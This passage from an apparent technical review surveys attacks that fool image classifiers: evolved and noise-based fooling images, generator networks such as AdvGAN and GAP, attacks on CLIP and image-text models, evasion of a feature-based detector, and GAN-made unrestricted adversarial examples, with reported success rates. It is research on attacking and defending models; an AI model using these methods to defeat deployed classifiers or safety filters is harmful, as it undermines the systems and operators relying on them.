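An obvious remedy is to add fooling images to the training data as a separate class. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on MNIST by putting 6,000 CPPN images in an eleventh class and retraining LeNet. They then evolved new images against the retrained network, added 1,000 of those to the class, and repeated the process until they had 15 networks. By then fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, but newly evolved images still reached a median confidence of 99.15%. The median fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but recovered in the next round both times.

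Retraining worked better on ImageNet. Adding 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, about seven times the size of an ordinary class, cut the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7% without changing its accuracy on ordinary photographs. However, retraining did not prevent fooling when the added class was of ordinary size.

Their explanation is that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. In a further test that supports this, the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures into the fooling class, although it had never seen pictures like them. It had learned to recognise the style of CPPN images, which is weak evidence that it would resist static or other kinds of pattern.

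### Random noise is often enough

Goodfellow and colleagues thought evolutionary algorithms were unnecessary for producing images with no recognisable content that a network would still classify. They used an older term, "rubbish class", for inputs that a person would not put in any of the training classes. They made such inputs by drawing every pixel at random from a normal distribution, and counted an error whenever a model gave any class a probability above one half. A network trained on MNIST made this error on 98.35% of 10,000 samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%, and a network trained on CIFAR-10 did so on 93.4% of 1,000 samples. A linear classifier made errors too, on 59.8% of the MNIST-sized samples.

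Noise alone does not let the attacker choose the class. The MNIST network classified 45.3% of its false positives as a 5 and none as an 8. To reach a chosen class, Goodfellow and colleagues took one gradient step from a random sample in the direction that raised the target's probability, and drew a new sample if that failed. On CIFAR-10, a single try succeeded 75.3% of the time on average. It always succeeded for frogs and trucks, but only 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes, the hardest class, which needed about four tries. Goodfellow and colleagues expected lower success rates with more classes, because a step towards one class can also raise the probability of another. They also argued that the regular shapes in the evolved images come from the CPPN and are not needed to fool a network.

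The MNIST result used inputs that an image file could not store, because about two thirds of the values in a standard normal sample lie outside the valid pixel range of 0 to 1.

### Why confidence rises far from the training data

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the errors to the near-linearity of networks, since a linear model's scores become more extreme the further an input lies from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) formalised this idea as a theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU, the most common non-linear function in image classifiers, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus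 a constant.

Now take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The input moves outward along a straight line. Since the regions are convex and finite in number, the line can't return to a region it has left, and it must eventually enter one where it stays for good. From there on, the logits are

zᵢ(αx) = α · (vᵢ · x) + aᵢ

where vᵢ holds the weights of class i in that region and aᵢ is a constant. The class with the largest vᵢ · x pulls ahead of every other at a steady rate, and softmax turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches 1. With two classes, no constants and a lead that grows by 2 for each unit of α, the confidence is 88% at α = 1, 99.8% at α = 3 and 99.995% at α = 5.

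The theorem holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have identical weights in the region where the line ends up. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it. They also show that not all classifiers behave this way. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each unit responds to how close the input is to a stored point. Far from all those points, every response approaches zero, and each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found in practice that an RBF network made no errors on noise, but they could not train deep versions that resisted attack and still fitted the training data well.

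Pixel values in real images are bounded, so, as Hein and colleagues note, the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. To test how far its result still holds, they took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and scaled up random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then moved every value back into the valid range, which at that factor leaves nearly nine tenths of the values at maximum brightness. The network still classified 99.9% of the resulting images with more than 95% confidence.

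They also tried two training methods to address the problem. One added smoothed random noise images to the training data and rewarded the network for spreading its probability evenly over the classes on these noise images. The other searched near each noise image for the version with the highest confidence, then trained on that version. The table shows the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks.

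| Input | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Smoothed random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise after a search for high confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other classes (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Training on plain noise also made the network much less confident about house numbers. But a search near the noise images still found versions that the network classified with very high confidence, much as evolution had kept finding new images that fooled the retrained LeNet. Training on worst-case noise worked far better and did not raise the test error. But the test searches were limited to the same distance from the noise images as the training searches, and an attacker like Nguyen and colleagues would not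 keep to such a limit. The network's confidence on photographs of unfamiliar objects did not change.

An ordinary classifier learns only which class is most probable given the image. Nguyen and colleagues had suggested a different solution, a model that also learns how probable the image itself is and so could discount its answer for any image that doesn't look like a photograph. They left the idea untested because the generative models of 2015 could not yet handle ImageNet. By 2018 Hein and colleagues thought the idea less promising, because other researchers had found generative models that gave high probabilities to images quite unlike their training data.

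### When the same search gives a recognisable picture

With access to the gradient, an attacker can raise a class's probability directly:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · ∇ pₜ(xₖ)

Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet picture with a little noise added, and followed the gradient until the target class's probability reached 99.99%. The results were mostly unrecognisable and looked different from both kinds of evolved image. Earlier researchers had used nearly the same procedure, with an added penalty that kept pixel values small, to show what a network had learned about a class. Their pictures had visible dog faces and cup handles.

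The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports the effects of such constraints. Shrinking the image's difference from the average image by 1% at every step made the objects easier to recognise, and the average confidence was still 98.6%. Blurring the image slightly at each step also made some objects clearer, but with stronger blurring many classes never reached 99% confidence. Each constraint rules out some images that the network classifies with high confidence but that look nothing like photographs.

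A generator rules out many more. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, a paper of 2016, the same three researchers joined with Dosovitskiy and Bengio to raise the class score by changing a latent vector z, and a trained generator G turned it into the image:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + α · ∇ pₜ(G(zₖ))

The full method also kept the latent vector close to those of real images and added a little noise. It produced pictures of ImageNet classes in which the classifier determined what was shown and the generator made it look like a photograph.

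In 2019 work on image synthesis with a single robust classifier, Santurkar and colleagues changed the classifier instead of using a generator. They used adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against it as it trains. They then started from a blurry random image and raised a class score, again with plain gradient steps on pixels, and recognisable objects appeared. Maximising a class score therefore produces a fooling image only when the classifier is ordinary and the search is free to leave the space of natural pictures.

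### Can people guess the label?

Nguyen and colleagues had not tested whether people found their images unrecognisable. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They told volunteers that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess the answers. In the first experiment, people saw one of 48 CPPN images with two labels, AlexNet's and a random one from the other images, and picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. In later experiments, they chose between AlexNet's first and second choices, or among all 48 labels. One group was asked to say what each image was, rather than guess the machine's answer. Another group matched labels to eight images of static, with real photographs of each class as a guide.

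Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance. For the fooling images, this share was between 81% and 98%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure didn't show how weak the agreement was. With 48 labels, chance is one match in 48, so a volunteer who matched the machine twice and differed 46 times counted as agreeing. They calculated that even blindfolded volunteers would have scored 45% on this measure. They then reanalysed the data to find the average share of images on which a person chose the machine's label.

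| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match eight static images to labels | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with AlexNet on as many as half of the images. A few images accounted for much of the agreement. One that AlexNet labelled "chain-link fence" looks like a chain-link fence. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

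Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people had been making educated guesses from colour and shape. For an image with a fluorescent orange curve, which AlexNet had classified as a volcano, they offered volunteers "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could contain such a curve. Across ten images with four labels each, volunteers agreed with AlexNet 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random and 25% expected by chance. AlexNet had classified the images with more than 99% confidence, even though all those alternatives were among its possible labels. In another experiment, they used different images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved for the same ten classes. Agreement was well above chance for the most recognisable images and below chance for the least recognisable.

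These figures come from tests that deliberately used hard alternatives and the worst images, so they do not estimate typical agreement. They do show that most of the patterns give people too little information to identify the object. Zhou and Firestone also doubted that their volunteers recognised most of the images or could have named the class without a list. They compared the task to seeing that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one. A classifier must pick a label, so it cannot answer that an image only looks like something. Their result still shows that the patterns contain some visible evidence for their labels, as Nguyen and colleagues had noticed with the baseball's stitching.

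### Later models

Unlike AlexNet and LeNet, some newer systems have no fixed list of classes. CLIP, a model from 2021, turns an image and a caption into vectors and scores their match by the cosine of the angle between them. It can classify an image by comparing it with a caption for each class and choosing the best match.

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that would match many captions. They maximised the image's lowest score across the chosen captions, so that matching only a few of them well was not enough. One noise-like image scored 0.54 or 0.55 with the titles of ten famous paintings, while the paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. An image made for 25 ImageNet classes outscored 99.92% of the real validation photographs of those classes. In an image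 search engine, it would come up first for nearly all of those classes.

The attack also worked without access to the model's weights. Freiberger and colleagues ran an evolutionary search over a VAE decoder's latent vectors, using only CLIP's scores, and the resulting image outscored 97.92% of the photographs. It looked less natural than an image they made by altering a photograph, so searching through a decoder does not always produce a realistic picture.

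The researchers trace the weakness to a gap between CLIP's image vectors and its caption vectors. Because the two groups occupy separate areas, even a photograph that matches its caption perfectly gets a similarity score of only about 0.3, which leaves room for an unnatural image to score higher. Shifting the two groups towards each other cut the 25-class image's success rate from 99.92% to 3.2%. This is only a partial remedy, because a new image made against the shifted model still outscored 63.2% of the photographs. The researchers found the same weakness in two newer models of this type, BLIP and SigLIP, but they tested those models with altered photographs, so the result does not show that noise-like images would also work.

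In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made unrecognisable images by starting with photographs that the network labelled correctly and altering them in steps that each lowered the loss for the original label. He required each image to move at least a set distance from the original, whereas attacks usually set a maximum distance. On CIFAR-10, the network kept the right label with about 100% confidence even when the photograph had become coloured noise. Five volunteers recognised 85% of the original pictures and 8% of the most altered ones. Five people are very few, but a drop of that size is hard to attribute to chance. The attack also preserved the label on a small vision transformer (a newer design than the convolutional networks in most of these experiments) and on ResNet-152, an older ImageNet network.

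Detectors that look for low confidence caught none of the CIFAR-10 images. A detector that compared the network's internal features with those of normal images caught all of them at first, but none after Borji added a small penalty for unusual features to the search.

He also reports that adversarial training gave no protection, because the attack succeeded every time against a network with 45% robust accuracy. In that test, the attack counted as successful if the network kept its label at a large distance from the original, even if people could still recognise the picture. Santurkar and colleagues' results give some reason to think that images made against such a network would be easier to recognise.

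## Can a neural network be trained to produce the alterations?

The attacks on photographs described so far solve a new optimisation problem for every image. The Carlini-Wagner attack can take many thousands of steps on one picture, and the resulting perturbation is of no use for the next one. In 2017 several groups each trained a second neural network to take a photograph and output a perturbation, or the whole altered picture, in a single pass.

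If G is this network and t the target class, the separate problems become one:

minimise the average of lossₜ(x + G(x)) over a collection of photographs x, while keeping G(x) small.

The attacker adjusts the weights of G and leaves the classifier's weights fixed. Each training step runs some photographs through G, runs the altered versions through the classifier, and measures how far the classifier's output is from the attacker's goal. The gradient then passes back through the classifier to the pixels, and from there to the weights of G. The photographs need no labels. Researchers call G a generator, although its input is usually a photograph rather than a latent vector.

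### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network g that outputs the altered image itself. For each training image it minimises

β · ‖g(x) − x‖ + ‖f(g(x)) − r(f(x), t)‖

where f(x) is the classifier's list of probabilities and both distances use the L2 norm. The first term keeps the altered image close to the original. The second pulls the classifier's output towards a list r, which the attacker constructs. The simplest choice would be 1 for the target and 0 for everything else. Baluja and Fischer instead used a reranking function, which copies the original probabilities, sets the target's entry to 1.5 times the highest of them, and rescales the list so that it adds up to 1.

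If a classifier gives cat 0.67, dog 0.24 and car 0.09, and car is the target, the entry for car becomes 1.5 × 0.67, or about 1. Rescaling then gives 0.52 for car, 0.35 for cat and 0.13 for dog, so car ranks first and cat stays ahead of dog. Baluja and Fischer expected that keeping the other classes in order would require only minimal changes to the image.

The researchers trained one network for each target digit on MNIST, using three designs and three values of β. At the highest β, the classifier reported the target digit for 62% to 69% of images, depending on the design. At the lowest, the range rose to 89% to 96%, but the altered digits looked less like the originals. The original digit was the classifier's second choice in more than 90% of the successes, so the reranking worked. The networks were more uneven than these averages suggest. With one design at the middle β, all ten networks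 succeeded on only 283 of 1,000 digits.

On ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception-ResNet v2, a strong classifier of the time, with four target classes: binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra. Networks that redrew the whole picture made the classifier output the target class for 56.6% to 92.1% of photographs. Networks that only added a perturbation succeeded for 43.2% to 85.6% on three of the classes but almost never for "volcano", even though Baluja and Fischer had tuned the training settings on that class. These perturbations also depended little on the photograph. One network put nearly the same ghostly piece of a soccer ball in the corner of every picture.

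These success rates are hard to compare with those of attacks that limit the size of the change, because β penalizes large changes without capping them. Baluja and Fischer did not report the time per image, but they argued that a trained network is faster than even the one-step gradient attack, as long as the network is not much larger than the classifier, because it does not need to compute a gradient.

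Each ImageNet network was trained for 6,400 steps on 20 photographs at a time, or 128,000 photographs in all. This takes about as many forward and backward passes through the classifier as a 20-step iterative attack on 6,400 images. Leaving aside the computation needed to run the new network, training therefore saves computation for an attacker with many thousands of images and one target class, but not for an attacker with a single picture.

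### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a discriminator D, which learns to tell altered images from real ones. Their method, AdvGAN, trains the generator on a sum of three losses, with weights a and b:

L_attack + a · L_GAN + b · L_hinge

- L_attack is the logit margin from the Carlini-Wagner attack.
- L_GAN is E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))], the usual GAN contest with altered images in place of invented ones.
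- L_hinge is E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c)]. It costs nothing until the perturbation's L2 norm exceeds c, and then rises with the excess.

The attacker needs the classifier to train AdvGAN but not afterwards, a setting that Xiao and colleagues call semi-whitebox. In this setting, they report attack success rates of 97.1% to 98.3% on three MNIST classifiers, 94.7% and 99.3% on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, and 100% on 100 ImageNet-style photographs, each with a random wrong class as its target. The L-infinity limits were 0.3 for MNIST, 8 brightness steps for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for the photographs. These limits are roughly twice the average changes that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on their own classifiers, which made the task easier for AdvGAN.

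AdvGAN made 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the one-step gradient attack and more than three hours for an optimisation attack. AdvGAN's time does not include training.

The discriminator was meant to make the images look realistic, but its clearest measured effect was on the success rate. On MNIST, success was 98.3% with all three losses and 91.1% without the discriminator. It was 86.2% with only the attack loss and a plain penalty on the alteration's size, which resembles Baluja and Fischer's objective. The researchers also showed 50 online workers pairs of original and altered photographs and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the altered one 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. However, the budget of 0.01 allowed changes of only about two and a half brightness steps, which are hard to see with or without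 a discriminator, and the workers saw no images made without one.

AdvGAN also has a black-box version. The attacker trains a copy to imitate the black-box model's answers, and trains the generator against the copy. When the copy learned only from ordinary images, the attack succeeded 10.3% and 13.3% of the time on two CIFAR-10 models. Success rose to 78.5% and 81.8% when the attacker alternated between training the generator and retraining the copy on the black-box model's answers to the generator's latest images. Without this retraining, the copy has no examples of how the black-box model responds to altered images.

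### AdvGAN against defended models

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, invited researchers to attack an adversarially trained digit classifier. They published the training code but kept the weights secret. Entrants submitted altered versions of the 10,000 test digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. Any wrong label counted as a success. AdvGAN finished first, with a score of 92.76%.

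That figure is the classifier's accuracy on AdvGAN's images, which caused errors on the other 7.24% of the digits. The runner-up ran projected gradient descent against three separately trained copies of the network and reduced accuracy to 93.54%, so AdvGAN won by 78 digits. After the organisers released the weights, white-box attacks eventually brought accuracy down to 88.00%.

Xiao and colleagues also tested 15 networks with three kinds of adversarial training. They made the images against undefended versions of the same networks, so the attack took no account of the defence. AdvGAN's success rate fell to between 5.6% and 18.7% on MNIST and between 13.9% and 29.5% on CIFAR-10. It still beat both the one-step attack and the optimisation attack on 14 of the 15 networks, but the defended networks resisted most of the images from all three.

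### Generative Adversarial Perturbations

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (GAP), built a generator that can take a photograph as input and make a perturbation for that image. It can also take one fixed pattern of random numbers and produce a single "universal" perturbation, which the attacker adds to every image.

GAP does not penalise large changes but rescales them, multiplying the generator's output by

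min(1, ε / ‖G‖)

If the budget is 10 brightness steps and the largest change in the output is 25, every entry shrinks to 0.4 of its size. The targeted loss is the logarithm of the cross-entropy for the target class. Halving the cross-entropy from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore lowers the loss as much as halving it from 8 to 4, so training keeps raising the target's probability even when it is already high.

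Poursaeed and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, changing no pixel by more than 10 brightness steps. Averaged over ten randomly drawn target classes, the classifier labeled 52.0% of images as the target with a universal perturbation and 89.1% with a separate perturbation for each image. Each perturbation took 0.28 milliseconds to make. Carlini and Wagner's earlier search was slower, but it reached every randomly chosen ImageNet target with far smaller changes.

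The universal perturbations contained shapes from the target class, much like the soccer ball in Baluja and Fischer's pictures. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, a concurrent 2017 paper, also shows targeted universal perturbations on ImageNet.

Poursaeed and colleagues also tried adding a discriminator's loss to the attack loss, and got worse results. They give no figures, and they tested universal perturbations on large photographs rather than a separate perturbation for each digit. Still, the main evidence for using a discriminator is Xiao and colleagues' single comparison on MNIST.

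GAP can also attack networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. The attacker chooses a target label for each pixel. For universal perturbations, GAP's trained network did about as well as an earlier iterative method. With a limit of 10 steps, one universal perturbation from GAP made 92.1% of pixels match the attacker's labels, compared with 91.0% for the iterative method. With a limit of 5 steps, the iterative method was slightly ahead, by 80.3% to 79.5%.

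### One network for many target classes

In all three designs, each network was trained to target one class. An attacker who wanted to choose freely among ImageNet's classes would have to train 1,000 networks, and *Dual-Flow* (2025) cites this amount of training as the reason such attacks were of limited use with many targets.

In *Once a MAN*, Han, Dong and colleagues (2019) introduced the Multi-target Adversarial Network (MAN), which takes the target class as a second input alongside the photograph. MAN turns the photograph into a stack of feature maps, each recording where some visual feature occurs. A small second network turns the target label into one number between 0 and 1 for each map, and the generator multiplies the maps by these numbers before it produces the altered image. The same photograph therefore gives different perturbations for different targets. The loss is the cross-entropy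 for the target class plus a penalty on the L2 distance from the original.

Han and colleagues also retested the earlier designs under a common limit, an L2 norm equivalent to 10 brightness steps per pixel value. The table shows how often each design, including MAN, reached the target when trained for a single class.

| Images | Classifier | ATN | GAP | MAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 88.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
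| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 82.0% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 88.0% | 94.2% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 93.2% | 97.0% | 99.3% |

GAP left almost no room for improvement on ImageNet when it had access to the classifier during training. Later work turned to classifiers the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker instead trains the generator against a substitute model, called a surrogate, and hopes that the images transfer to the target.

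Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, found that a single generator became less effective as the number of target classes grew, and that similar classes interfered with each other most. So they split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into groups of dissimilar ones and trained 10 to 20 generators, one per group. With one surrogate model, the resulting images were classified as the chosen class 29.1% of the time on average across six models.

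For a smaller set of targets, a single generator averaged a 36.4% success rate against three adversarially trained classifiers, compared with about 5% for an earlier method that used one generator per class. The three classifiers had trained on one-step adversarial examples, so Yang and colleagues' result does not show how the generator would do against a network trained on iterative attacks, like the one in the MNIST challenge.

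They also stretched the perturbations to the full brightness range and gave them to classifiers without the photographs. The classifiers assigned the generator's perturbations to the target class with high confidence, while the perturbation from an iterative attack behaved like noise. The generator had in effect learned to draw a faint fooling image for each class.

### Targets given as words or pictures

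Yang and colleagues specified the generator's target class with a list containing a single 1 and 999 zeros. Such a list carries no information about what the class is like, so "tabby" is as far from "Egyptian cat" as from "fire engine". *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2024) replaced the list with CLIP's vector for a text describing the class. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attributes better performance to that change, and guides the generator with a two-dimensional array.

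A generator can also take its target from a sample picture, which lets it target classes it was not trained on. *Any Target Can be Offense* (2024) pursued this goal, and the method in *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) needs only one image of the new class. Its generator trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) on one graphics card, and its alterations were limited to 16 brightness steps.

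*AnyAttack* (2024) uses no classes and attacks models that combine images and text. A fixed encoder turns the target picture into a vector, and a trained decoder turns the vector into noise, which the attacker adds to an unrelated photograph. *VisInject* (2026) reuses the published weights without retraining, so making a new adversarial image takes almost no computation. It also notes that the method lets the attacker choose any target picture but provides no way to encode a particular phrase for the model to output.

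AnyAttack's noise depends on the target picture and not on the photograph it is added to, so it is a universal perturbation for that target. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) argues that shared perturbations cannot work on every image, which is consistent with GAP's lower success rate when it used one. The paper's generator makes separate noise for each photograph. It is trained so that a publicly available encoder gives the altered photograph nearly the same features as a chosen "threat image".

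Unlike an iterative attack, a generator that runs only once also cannot correct its own mistakes. Running AdvGAN again on its own output does not solve this. According to *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025), the perturbation then grows rapidly because each pass treats the altered image as a new original. The paper instead gives the generator information about the initial image at every pass.

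## How are new, realistic images made that people and classifiers label differently?

AdvGAN and similar networks alter existing photographs. A generator can instead make a new picture from a latent vector. This picture has no original, so it may differ from every known photograph in shape, pose or lighting, and the attacker has far more possible images to choose from. But people won't necessarily see the intended class in a generated picture.

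### Searching around a photograph's latent vector

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, still started from an existing image but changed its latent vector. They first trained a GAN on unlabelled images. A GAN has no encoder, so they also trained an inverter I, a network that estimates the latent vector from which the generator G would produce a given image. The inverter's loss has two terms. One penalises the difference between a real image x and its reconstruction G(I(x)). The other penalises the difference between a random latent vector z and I(G(z)), the vector that the inverter recovers from the generated image.

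The attack then looks for

the vector v closest to I(x) for which C(G(v)) ≠ C(x)

where C is the classifier's label. This is the untargeted smallest-change problem again, with the distance measured between latent vectors instead of pixels. A short move in the latent space can thicken or tilt a pen stroke, which alters many pixels at once but still looks like handwriting.

The search uses only the classifier's labels, not its gradients, so it also works on classifiers that have no gradients, such as a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote). The simpler version draws 5,000 random vectors within a small distance of I(x), turns them into pictures and classifies them. If no label changes, it widens the range by 0.01 and tries again. It then keeps the vector closest to I(x) that changed the label. A faster version starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it, which takes about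 a quarter of the time.

On MNIST, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 was enough to make LeNet classify it as a 3. The average latent distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, with 98.71%. Among 80 other classifiers, the more accurate ones also tended to need larger changes. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest using the distance to compare classifiers when no labelled data is available.

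The problem with that use is that the search widens until the label changes, so even a perfect classifier would eventually change its answer, once the 5 had really become a 3. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small latent changes preserve the class, and that some of the generated pictures did look like a different class. In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question, people said that 88% of the images made against the random forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those made against LeNet. They also preferred the method's changes to those of the fast gradient sign method 78% of the time. The researchers did not ask people which digit they saw.

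The same doubt applies to their colour pictures, which showed churches and towers at 64 by 64 pixels. To change the label from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or turned a tree into a tower. If a picture now contains a tower, the label "tower" may not be an error. The classifier was also weak: it was 71.3% accurate on two classes.

### Making a new image of a chosen class

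Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did without the starting photograph and put people's judgement into the definition. Let o(x) be the label that people give an image x. It exists only for images that look legitimate to them. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image x for which

o(x) exists and C(x) ≠ o(x).

This definition includes photographs changed slightly to fool a classifier and ordinary photographs that the classifier mislabels, but not fooling images, since people can't label them. Song and colleagues give the example of an attacker who replaces a stop sign with a new one. The font and size may differ from the old sign's, as long as drivers still see a stop sign. The organisers of a contest on such images chose the same name at about the same time.

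To find such images on purpose, Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN. Its generator G takes a latent vector z and a class label, so G(z, 3) should be a picture of a 3 for any z. During training, a second classifier c learns to predict the labels of both real and generated images, and the generator's loss falls when c predicts the label the generator was given.

For the attack, the generator's weights stay fixed. The attacker picks a source class s and a target class t, draws a random latent vector z⁰, and then adjusts a copy z of it by gradient descent to minimise

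L₀ + λ₁ · L₁ + λ₂ · L₂

The three terms are:

- L₀ = −log pₜ(G(z, s)), where pₜ is the attacked classifier's probability for the target class. This term makes the picture fool the classifier.
- L₁ = the average over all entries i of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0). Each entry of the latent vector may move by ε at no cost, and beyond that the penalty grows with the excess.
- L₂ = −log c_s(G(z, s)), where c_s is the auxiliary classifier's probability for the source class. This term is meant to keep the picture in the source class.

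Suppose a latent vector has two entries, ε is 0.1, and the search has moved the entries by 0.05 and 0.3. The first move is within ε and adds no penalty. The second exceeds ε by 0.2, so L₁, the average excess over the two entries, is 0.1. With λ₁ at 50, the penalty is 5. Raising the target's probability from 1% to 50% lowers L₀ by only 3.9, so the search would look for another way to raise the probability. Song and colleagues included L₁ to vary the images, because without it the search might produce the same picture of a class every time.

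L₂ should help because the auxiliary classifier probably doesn't share the attacked classifier's weaknesses. How much it helps is unclear, because Song and colleagues set λ₂ to zero in every attack on MNIST. In those attacks, only closeness to z⁰ and the generator's reliability kept a generated 3 recognizable as a 3.

Each search runs for 100 to 500 steps. If the classifier still doesn't report the target class, the attacker draws a new z⁰ and starts again.

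A second version adds a small perturbation to the generated picture:

G(z, s) + ε_attack · tanh(τ)

Here τ has one entry per pixel value, and the attacker optimises it together with z. The tanh function keeps every change within ε_attack, which was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for the other datasets. An ordinary perturbation attack is a special case where the "generator" returns photographs from the test set.

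### What the success rate counts

The attack repeats until the classifier assigns the image a label other than the intended class. This mismatch can be the classifier's mistake or the generator's. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures that should show a 3, but 20 of them look like an 8. The classifier correctly labels those 20 as 8s and misclassifies 10 of the real 3s. An attacker who keeps only the mismatches has 30 images, and two thirds of them are the generator's mistakes, even though the generator was right 98% of the time.

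Song and colleagues therefore had people label every image. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each chose from the full list of classes, or chose "N/A" if the image was not legitimate or belonged to no class. The majority vote counted as the true label. In a trial with ordinary MNIST digits, the majority was right 99.6% of the time. The generated images were harder, and all five workers agreed on only about half of them. The success rate is the share of finished images to which the majority gave the source label.

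They also give a theoretical reason to expect the classifier to be at fault more often than the generator. A latent vector has far fewer entries than an image, so fewer small effects add up when every entry changes slightly. The generator should therefore be less likely to change what it draws than the classifier is to change its label. They prove a bound of this kind for random linear functions and conjecture that something similar holds for trained networks.

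### Certified and adversarially trained classifiers

Song and colleagues first attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which come with a proof that, for particular images, no perturbation up to a stated size can change the classifier's label. For Kolter and Wong's classifier, the proof covered 94.2% of the test images for perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, so attacks within that limit could cause errors on at most 5.8%. For the classifier of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, the maximum was 35%.

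For each digit and each classifier, the researchers made 1,000 untargeted images without added noise. Workers saw the intended digit in 88.8% of the images made against Kolter and Wong's classifier and in 86.6% of those made against the other classifier. The rates for 1s were much lower, at 57.3% and 48.3%, while every other digit was above 80%. The method may work less well for 1s because a 1 is often a single stroke, which a small addition can turn into something else.

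Comparing 88.8% with 5.8% is misleading, because the 5.8% is a share of all test images, whereas the 88.8% is a share of images that had already fooled the classifier. An attacker who needed a million attempts to find ten errors, and whose workers confirmed nine of them, would report a success rate of 90%. Song and colleagues also say that their result does not break the certified defences, since the proofs never covered images of this kind. They did show that gradient descent on a latent vector can find thousands of legible digits that these classifiers misclassify.

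They then ran targeted attacks on three adversarially trained classifiers and made 100 images for each pair of source and target class. The MNIST network came from Madry and colleagues' public challenge. On CelebA the task was to tell female from male faces, so the target was the other class. The table compares the results with errors from untargeted projected gradient descent on ordinary test images, except for MNIST, where the comparison is with the best public result against the network at the time.

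| Collection | Accuracy without attack | Errors under small perturbations | New images | New images with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

Song and colleagues warn that the columns are not directly comparable, because the perturbation attacks were untargeted and limited to small changes. The two kinds of success rate also have different denominators, as they do in the certified tests. The SVHN classifier was not very robust, since small perturbations caused errors on 59.9% of images.

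The attacker also had more data than the defender. Song and colleagues trained each classifier only on the training images, but trained the generator on every image available, including the test set. For SVHN, the generator had about 630,000 images and the classifier had about 73,000. They justified this by assuming that real attackers can collect many images. The assumption is reasonable, but it is unclear how much of the attack's success came from kinds of images missing from the classifier's training data.

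All three tasks were simple because people had to label the images. Song and colleagues avoided CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing pictures because workers would have found their labels more ambiguous. This limited the attack to images that people could sort quickly and reliably.

### Could people pick out the fakes?

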